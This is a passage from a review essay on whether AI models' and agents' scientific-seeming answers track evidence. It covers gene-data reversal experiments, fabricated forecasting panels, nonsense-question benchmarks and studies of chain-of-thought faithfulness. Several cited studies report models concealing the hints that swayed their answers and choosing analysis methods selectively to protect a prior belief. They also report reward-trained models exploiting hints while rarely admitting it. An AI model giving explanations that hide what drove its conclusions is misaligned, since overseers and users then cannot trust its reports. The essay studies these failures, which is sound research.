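The multiple-choice format causes part of the problem. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents never chose it on intact data but chose it in 57% of runs after the withdrawal. Credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had noticed that a gene was missing but still gave the expected answer, calling it a "low-confidence extrapolation". With the new option, it declined to answer. Many of the failures after withdrawal therefore happened because the test required a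 guess, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks would predict. After a reversal, agents chose the option only 6% of the time, which is reasonable because reversed data do support an answer.

### Whether distrusting strange data is rational

A scientist who found a familiar gene missing from its usual cells might suspect a labelling error before doubting decades of research. An agent that keeps its original answer could be reasoning the same way.

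Suppose an agent is 98% sure of the original answer, so the odds in its favour are 49 to 1. It then finds data that are 20 times likelier if the rival answer is true. That would be a reasonable figure if a mix-up in the files could produce such data about one time in twenty. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times \frac{1}{20} = 49 \times \frac{1}{20} = 2.45$$

The original answer is still about 2.5 times as probable as the rival, so a rational agent would keep it but lower its confidence from 98% to about 71%. It would switch only if the new evidence were more than 49 times as likely under the rival answer as under the original.

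One run by Sonnet fits this description. Zhang and Li had edited the data to move the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet found the gene far more active in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from what it already knew. A human analyst might do the same and report the anomaly. EGA gives no credit for this, however well the agent explains itself, because the answer has to change with the data.

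The wording of some questions also favours answering from memory. The PECAM1 question, for example, is about which marker researchers used, and swapping columns in a file doesn't change that.

Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also find that agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of two cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% versus 61%). If agents were distrusting only implausible data, the difference should be larger. Failing to mention a conflict matters even when the answer is defensible, because a user who isn't told about the conflict can't investigate it. But it doesn't prove that the agents reasoned badly, since an agent could weigh the evidence sensibly and still not report the conflict.

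Other experiments show that models can weigh memory against data roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models predict quantities from formulas in which two inputs play different roles. A beam's depth, for instance, affects how far it bends much more than its width does. The researchers first gave the models five examples with equal depth and width, so that only the names could show which input mattered more. They then replaced some of these with examples in which the roles were reversed.

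Scores ranged from +1, for predictions that followed the roles the names imply, to −1, for predictions that followed the reversed roles. When all five examples contradicted the names, the typical score was −0.24. With the same examples but no meaningful names in the inputs, it was −0.86, so the names slowed the change but did not prevent it. With twenty examples, the names' influence declined toward zero as more of the examples contradicted them. For four of the five models, a simulated Bayesian reasoner fitted to cases with few contradictions predicted the results for cases with many.

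This supports the rational reading, but the models gave very different weight to prior knowledge. On a scale where 0 means the names have no effect and 1 means the examples have none, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. Relying more on the names made predictions more accurate when the examples were uninformative, but less responsive to examples that contradicted the names. Two models could therefore update sensibly and still give different answers from the same data, and a user wouldn't know which prior assumption had affected the answer.

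Agents with more freedom sometimes fail to update their conclusions rationally. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents 20,000 invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The prompt described the exposure as either alcohol or a COVID-19 vaccine, but the numbers were the same. All four agents had rated alcohol the more likely cause beforehand, and three then found harm from alcohol much more often than from the vaccine.

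Different starting beliefs could justify different conclusions, so Yang also examined how the agents reached their conclusions. The correct analysis left out two variables measured after the exposure. Including them hid a real harm in one design and created a false appearance of harm in the other, where the exposure was harmless. A sound reason for including them shouldn't depend on which way they move the result. The table shows how often each agent's preferred analysis included them.

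| Agent | Including them hides real harm: alcohol, vaccine | Including them creates false harm: alcohol, vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6%, 66% | 0%, 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40%, 72% | 20%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0%, 8% | 12%, 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Opus made the mistake in two-thirds of the vaccine runs when the mistake hid the harm, and in none when it would have made the vaccine look dangerous. GLM and Gemini made it more often for the vaccine than for alcohol in the first design, and only for alcohol in the second. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to protect a prior belief. A Bayesian with a strong belief about vaccines might discount the result, but would have no reason to change the method depending on the result.

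GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the mistake, often by applying one fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results. But in the gene experiment it kept its original answers about as often as the Claude agents did. Choosing a method consistently doesn't seem to prevent an agent from relying on a remembered answer.

Whether a model revises a belief may also depend on where the belief came from. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) put a false claim about particle signals in the prompt for a physics simulation task and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate the relevant quantity. All five runs rejected the claim when their data contradicted it, though one then defended its preferred measure with statements that its own tables refuted. Five runs are very few, but an agent may more readily reject a claim it has been told to examine than one it learned in training and has not been prompted to question.

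### Missing images and implausible trials

The gene experiment covers one field, but models can also do well in medical imaging without the intended evidence. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images and videos from six benchmarks, and four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The models often described the missing images in detail. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model gave the same answer and a detailed visual explanation whether it received the correct medical image or one from a different case.

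Success without the images doesn't have to come from medical knowledge. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing the X-rays, apparently by using patterns in how the questions were written. Such patterns are unlikely to explain most of the success without data in the gene experiment, because accuracy there fell almost to chance when codes replaced the names.

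Models can also follow evidence that they ought to question. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models questions about medical treatments and reports of the relevant clinical trials, but replaced the real treatment with something implausible or dangerous, such as a bowling ball or heroin. The models mostly gave the conclusion that the altered reports supported, confidently and without caveats. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the replacements raised each model's rate of answering "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average.

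The models were older than those in the gene experiment, and they could repeat results stated in the trial reports, whereas an agent given a table of gene activity has to draw the conclusion itself. A model that recommends heroin because the altered trials favour it does well by the standard of following reversed evidence. A fuller test of scientific judgment would therefore need some cases in which the right response is to reject the evidence and explain why.

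## How models respond to expert-looking material with no content

Most readers would notice something wrong with a clinical trial of bowling balls. Other tests use material that looks right even to a specialist but can't support an answer, such as market indicators that don't predict prices or technical questions that make no sense.

### Predicting prices from an invented panel

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models to act as an analyst's assistant. A client wanted to know whether the price of an asset, such as Bitcoin, would be higher on a later date. The periods were short enough that the direction was close to a coin flip. The model could give a probability, ask for a web search (which the prompt said couldn't cover future events), or decline because nobody could know. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment and treats declining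 as correct.

The main experiment used 24 combinations of an asset and a date, each with several displays of data.

| What the model saw | Share of responses that committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| A short display: price, seven-day change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real indicators | 37.6% |
| The same panel with every figure taken from another date | 36.8% |

Aggarwal sometimes calls the first condition "no panel", but it contained some data. On a separate set of 40 questions, models committed 6.5% of the time with no data at all and 54.0% with a full panel.

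The last two rows used the same question, layout and options, and differed only in whether the figures were true. Replacing true figures with false ones lowered commitment by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the increase over the short display can't have depended on the figures being true. In a test of seven models on Bitcoin-style assets, commitment did rise with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

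This doesn't show that the models ignored the figures' content. The invented figures agreed with one another, so an agent that studied all of them would also have treated the two panels alike. A doctor would make the same kind of mistake if another patient's blood test were labelled with her own patient's name. Commitment fell to 3.5% when the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, so the models did detect irrelevance when it was visible.

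Real panels didn't help, which is the better evidence that committing was a mistake. In the set of 40 questions, the models' answers with a full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for answering 50% every time. Their AUROC was 0.346, which means they tended to give higher probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen than to those that did. This may be partly bad luck, because the models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a few market reversals would have made them all wrong together.

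Many of the answers counted as commitments were also weak. With the full panel, the average stated probability was only 7.7 points from 50%. If an answer has to be at least 15 points from 50% to count, the commitment rate on the 40 questions falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The panel mostly led models to give a forecast, and many of those forecasts were around 57%.

### Which models responded to the panel

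Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. In one version in the table, Aggarwal replaced six technical indicators but kept the true price and market description.

| Models | Short display | Full real panel | Six indicators replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
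| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% |
| Two OpenAI models, Gemma 4 31B | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus, two Grok models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three models from one developer therefore produced nearly all of the effect. Qwen's result of zero is doubtful, because three-quarters of its responses were unreadable and counted as non-commitments. The ranking of the models also isn't stable across question sets. On questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Haiku never committed when it saw a panel, while Opus committed 86.1% of the time.

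The models had no trouble reading the panels. When Aggarwal attached questions that the data could answer, such as whether a certain indicator was above 42.6, the twelve models answered 859 of 864 and made one mistake.

The models could also usually recognise an unknowable question. When told to classify each question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the full-panel and no-data conditions, they committed on only 4 of the 910 questions they had classified that way. With the full panel, the instruction reduced the overall commitment rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it to 47.6%.

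This supports the view that models can distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't, at least when someone asks them to. The instruction may also have worked partly as a hint, since an explicit "unknowable" option was enough to suppress the effect in pilot runs. A hint can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction did not measurably worsen results on the answerable questions. However, a user who doesn't suspect a problem won't give the model such a hint.

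### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some of the unknowable cases came with an impressive but useless panel, and matched cases had a panel that settled the question. The model therefore couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

After training, the model never committed to an answer on the original 40 questions. It also learned to decline unknowable questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather while still answering those that the panels could settle. In six separate training runs, it declined unknowable cryptocurrency questions at a rate 62 to 100 percentage points higher than answerable ones.

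The unknowable questions were about the future and the answerable ones about the present, so a model could have produced this result by declining anything containing "will". Aggarwal checked this with answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and unknowable questions about the present, such as one about a die that someone had already rolled and covered. The trained model declined all of these unknowable questions and none of the answerable ones, so it had learned more than a rule about tense, although words such as "fair" and "covered" may have helped it.

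The habit was much weaker when the prompt allowed only a decision and a probability, with no reasoning. In one run, the model stopped distinguishing unknowable questions from answerable ones. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%. In most runs, the model chose a pointless web search instead of refusing, but in one run, a variant trained on 516 cases answered all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions, giving a probability each time.

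Aggarwal concludes that the training holds exactly when the format lets the model reason. That is slightly overstated, since one of the runs still separated the two kinds of question by 83 to 100 points without any reasoning. The formats were also tested on partly different questions.

Aggarwal worked alone, and nobody else has repeated the study yet. The weather questions are its weakest part. Their panels included a real forecast of the chance of rain, which carries some information even ten days ahead, so a model that repeated the figure may have been right to do so. Of the three additional subjects, weather also showed the largest effect, and it had no recorded outcomes to check the answers against. Aggarwal chose the five-percentage-point margin for calling the real and invented panels equivalent after seeing the first estimate of the difference.

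### Technical questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's benchmark BullshitBench consists of questions that have no answer because their premises are incoherent. The current version, described on the project's page, *BullshitBench v2* (2026), has 100 questions, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They were built with 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it can't work. One legal question, for example, relies on the "fiduciary intensity" of passages in a board resolution, a quantity that doesn't exist.

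Three judge models grade each response, and the benchmark averages their scores. A response gets 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising a problem but still working with the premise, and 0 for treating the nonsense as valid. This test measures how a model responds to someone else's claims, unlike Liang and colleagues' four kinds of machine bullshit, which describe faults in a model's own claims.

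Until the second half of 2025, models of every make accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Arena, a company that compares AI models, reports how the share of clear rejections then changed:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
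| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, the best result from another developer. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

Size alone doesn't explain these differences. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, lower than Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several model families worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to answer the question instead of considering whether they should answer it. The sharp improvement between Claude generations suggests that developers can train models to object, as the training-rewards view would predict.

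### Does the benchmark reward bluntness?

In *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, Ashita Orbis analysed 8,000 responses and argues that the score reflects both whether a model detects the nonsense and whether it objects bluntly. The judges' instructions give 0 to a response that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. A model that notices the problem but tries to be helpful can therefore get the same score as one that notices nothing.

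In answering the legal question, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that fiduciary intensity "is not a standard legal term", then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response 0. Orbis searched the failed responses for explicit signs of detection, such as "nonsensical" or "not a real concept", and found them in 194 of 3,242, or about 6%.

Giving those responses 1 point instead of 0 would barely change the results. OpenAI's average would rise from 0.769 to 0.782 out of 2, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. Even if every mention of a metaphor or analogy counted as detection, OpenAI's average would reach only 0.860. A phrase search can miss doubts expressed differently, but on this evidence, how the models word their objections explains little of Anthropic's lead.

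The critique is stronger on response length. Claude models wrote about 1,500 characters per response, compared with about 3,900 for models with no known connection to Claude. The judges had to decide whether the answer outweighed the objection, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. When reasoning made a model's responses longer, its score tended to fall. Orbis interprets this as a fault in the scoring and cites a case where Gemini 3 Pro rejected a question without reasoning, but with reasoning called it "a magnificent question" and tried to answer it. That example seems to support the benchmark, because a user who received the second response would have no reason to doubt the premise, however much the model had understood.

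Judge favouritism doesn't explain Claude's lead either. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, while the GPT judge gave OpenAI's models noticeably generous scores. According to the companion post *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, Orbis did the analysis in an afternoon with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so the finer statistics deserve some caution.

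The benchmark's strictness is reasonable for someone who has to act on the response, because a warning followed by three pages of invented method is easy to miss. Orbis accepts this point. But some of the project's charts label the score "detection rate", which is the wrong name because the score also depends on how clearly a model objects.

### Invented terms and the questions around them

Asking about the same invented term in two ways can help separate a model's ability to detect that the term is invented from its style of response. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked each model whether a term existed, and also asked for details such as what it meant and when it originated. They counted any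 response that didn't abstain as a failure.

 

These are some of the failure rates for invented terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |

Most of these models could say that a term did not exist, but they often explained it when the question was worded as if it did. Similarly, with the price panels, models recognised an unknowable question mainly when asked to. This also suggests that BullshitBench underestimates what models can detect, since all its questions are worded as if the nonsense were real.

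Some of the "failures" may be sensible, however. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", includes the name of a real drug, and a model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by that drug has interpreted it much as a doctor would. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) draws the relevant distinction between odd sentences that a suitable context can make meaningful and pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", that no context can make meaningful.

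Abstaining isn't always a sign of good judgment either. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Abstention on invented terms correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real terms (0.78) than on common ones (0.31), so a model may be responding to unfamiliarity rather than non-existence.

### What a better test needs

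BullshitBench has no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Objecting to sensible questions is an old problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) tested GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to answer "yo be real" to nonsense. It gave this reply when asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is an unusual but meaningful question.

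A better test would match each nonsense question with a sensible one in the same vocabulary, and would include a plain-language version of both. For the twelve schools, a set might look like this:

| | Sensible | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | What was the adjusted mean difference in daily attendance after the schedule change? | What is the circadian viscosity of the attendance register after the schedule change? |
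| Plain | Did more pupils turn up once lessons started later? | How thick and sticky is the register's sleep once lessons start later? |

The sensible questions show whether a model objects selectively, and the plain ones show whether technical vocabulary hides the nonsense. Suppose two models objected at these rates:

| Model | Technical nonsense | Technical sensible | Plain nonsense | Plain sensible |
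|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 92% | 58% |
| B | 75% | 5% | 95% | 4% |

Model A would score best if only technical nonsense counted, but it also rejects most of the sensible questions. On technical questions, its objection rate is only 30 points higher for nonsense than for sense, compared with 70 points for model B. Technical vocabulary affects model B more, reducing its gap by 21 points from 91 in plain language. Model A's gap falls by only 4 points, because it objects to nearly everything however the question is worded.

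Existing studies have used parts of this design. Aggarwal paired unknowable questions with answerable ones about the same panels. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) matched 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", with 50 about real ones. It also included real names that might sound invented, such as Vanuatu. Neither study compared the same nonsense in technical and plain language.

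The plain versions would be the hardest part to write, because nonsense has no meaning to preserve. The writer would have to keep the same error, such as giving a register a physical property it can't have, and specialists would need to confirm that the technical version makes no sense under any reasonable definition of its terms. If some reasonable definition would make it meaningful, asking the user what the term means should count as a good response. Judges could separately score whether the model noticed the problem and whether its response would make a reader aware of it.

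## Whether the written reasoning shows how the conclusion was reached

A scholarly argument presents its evidence as the writer's reason for reaching the conclusion. In the invented paragraph about school start times, "analysis of the twelve participating schools demonstrates" implies that the writer studied the figures and drew the conclusion from them. A model's written step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, likewise implies that the steps led to the conclusion. A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the conclusion.

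*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning shows how a model reached its conclusion only if each stated step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, and the account includes every major influence. The paper adds that the reasoning should be sound, but this condition fits poorly with the others, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. Many researchers already treat written reasoning as a record of the model's computation. Of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, 21.7% did so, according to a model used to classify them.

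### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating.

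The imitation view describes this explanation well, although the model did calculate the answer. But the model wrote the explanation after answering. When it writes its steps before answering, later steps can use earlier ones, so the text may be part of the computation.

The researchers found that Claude's written reasoning sometimes matched its computation and sometimes didn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step that it wrote down. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The researchers' method captures only part of a model's computation, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

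### Planting a hint

Tracing even a short prompt takes hours, so most studies test faithfulness from the outside:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor would choose C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning admits the hint's influence.

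The result is an acknowledgment rate:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and its influence is disclosed in the reasoning for 50 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%, because the 800 unchanged answers are excluded. Some answers may change by chance, so *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, with hints that suggest wrong answers the model is unlikely to reach by guessing.

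Barez and colleagues describe an influential early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the answers and never mentioned the pattern.

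In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the reasoning in that study was longer when it left out a hint than when it mentioned one. When training that rewarded final answers led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This fits the view that models learn whatever earns the reward, since the reward did not favour an honest account.

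### Newer models and less obvious hints

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates aren't inevitable. But the figures depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words related to that hint.

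| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most open model in the first study, mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. Someone who read only its answers would rarely learn what had influenced them. The word search probably exaggerates the difference between thinking and answers, because it counted words like "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking. But GPT-OSS-120B used no hint-related words in 819 answers, which is hard to explain by length alone.

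Hints can also reach a model through a tool, as most of a research agent's evidence does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The same wording appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

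When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models. In four of those, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored answers without recording the decision when the preference was in the user's message. The instruction can therefore narrow the gap without making a model's reasoning more open.

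### Whether omitting the hint makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an account can be incomplete without being false. Any short explanation has to leave out much of what happens in a large network. When reasoning failed the hint test, they replaced it with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

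They also sampled each explanation repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B would mention it approached 90%. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete. A 13% chance of a mention in each explanation would be enough to produce this result, since $1 - 0.87^{16}$ is about 89%. A reader normally gets one explanation, which in that case would omit the professor 87% of the time. The hint test counts only hints that changed the answer, so the omitted influence was not a minor one.

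Written reasoning seems more dependable when a model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a replication with eleven models, found that every model followed some simple hints without saying so. The models seldom did this with complex hints, which take work to use, although Qwen3.5-122B was a clear exception.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difference inside two large models. On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the reasoning early on these questions cut up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on difficult science questions. The text changed course almost only in responses where the internal signal also shifted sharply, so these changes were not just stylistic. When writing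 a literature review, a model may both reason through unfamiliar papers and justify a familiar conclusion it had already reached.

### Good conclusions with false explanations, and the reverse

Faithfulness concerns how an explanation relates to the process that produced a conclusion, while evidential support concerns how the conclusion relates to the evidence. Either can be present without the other. Suppose a model reports that attendance rose in the twelve schools:

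| | The figures show a rise | The figures show a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | It compared the averages and says so | It relied on a head teacher's opinion and says so |
| Unfaithful explanation | It remembered that later starts are supposed to help, then cites the averages as its reason | It relied on the head teacher's opinion, then cites a misread average as its reason |

In the addition example, the model's answer is correct but its explanation is unfaithful. Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that the sum is 95, even though the model didn't use it. A reader can check such an argument, but shouldn't assume that the model will follow it in the next case. The proof about single runs showed that the same report could come from an agent that would have ignored a fall.

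Sometimes a model gives the correct answer even though its written steps don't lead to it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the correction. The other sides are 5 and 12, so its final perimeter of 30 is right, but anyone following the written steps would get 33.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, of six leading models asked to judge authors' ages, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and stated the highest confidence. After learning the right answer, it used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. The paper's interpretation is that these explanations are plausible text rather than reports of how the model judged. But a model that relied heavily on stereotypes and accurately reported doing so would produce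 the same pattern, so the explanations may be true.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. That low rate is compatible with the same model's poor result on hints, because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while this test looked for contradictions across ordinary questions.

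*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they predict what a model does when the prompt changes. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. One possible explanation was that the variable names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Reversing the evidence, as in the gene experiment, similarly tests whether the conclusion of a scholarly argument depends on its stated grounds.

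### Agents that ignore their own results

An agent's written reasoning can reveal poor scientific practice even if it isn't a complete record. The earlier figures on agents that ignored evidence come from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields, on tasks that included simulating molecules and identifying unknown compounds. In a sample of the runs, they labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, revisions or commitments, and recorded how they were connected.

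Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the sampled runs and never updated a belief in 71%. The 26% cited earlier is the share of runs in which they revised a belief after evidence refuted it. An agent whose first hypothesis was right would have had nothing to revise, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents changed their minds when refuted.

Agents ignored evidence most often, at a rate of 82%, in tasks with a set procedure, where they can often succeed without discussing each result. The rate was still 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is harder to excuse. Agents used several independent tests to check the same hypothesis in only 7% of all the sampled runs.

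The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all a generation or more old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the runs, including its own, though its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time on 25 runs. A more basic problem is that the labels depend on what the agents wrote. An agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it, and one that wrote "this result changes my view" could be credited with a revision that had no effect on its work.

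### A log of beliefs and evidence

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) proposed a remedy in which agents record each belief and the evidence that changed it. An agent logs every hypothesis with a probability that it is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check, and earlier entries stay in the log. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason for shelving one it can't test further.

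They tested this with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors, and why. On one question, they compared the agent that used the log with one that planned its work without it, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its labelled steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. With the log, 78% of the transitions from evidence led to a belief update. This shows that the agent with the log followed the protocol, but it had been told to make such updates, and the planning agent had no equivalent place to record them.

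Some entries seem to record real responses to evidence. On one question, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It gave a refined version 0.58, then lowered that to 0.18 and turned to other explanations. But it never overturned a hypothesis that had started above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested its favourites severely enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for "supported", though the agent could draw on evidence from the earlier ones.

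The log makes the agent's judgments easier to challenge. In one entry, a piece of evidence lowered a probability from 0.35 to 0.16. The change in the odds is

$$\frac{0.16/0.84}{0.35/0.65} \approx 0.35$$

By Bayes' rule, the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A specialist can dispute that figure much more easily than a sentence such as "the results cast doubt on this explanation".

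Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, also call for a lasting record of an agent's beliefs. Two of them worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, so this isn't independent support. In that study, the software around a model accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. The study compared two general-purpose designs, neither of which had a belief log, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from one.

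A log can still be a matter of style rather than evidence of how the agent reasoned. The order of the entries is fixed, but the agent chooses the probabilities, so it could decide on a conclusion first and then enter numbers that lead to it. To check, researchers could restart an agent from a saved point, reverse the result of one test and see whether its belief moves the other way. They could also change a recorded probability and see whether the agent chooses different experiments. If neither change has any effect, the log doesn't show the reasoning behind the conclusion, if there was any.

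## What happens when papers, research ideas and proofs are checked

An agent can describe its reasoning accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion. Other people have to check the conclusion by reviewing the paper or carrying out the idea. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof. If scholarly style reflects evidence, polished work should tend to pass these checks.

### Complex wording and publication

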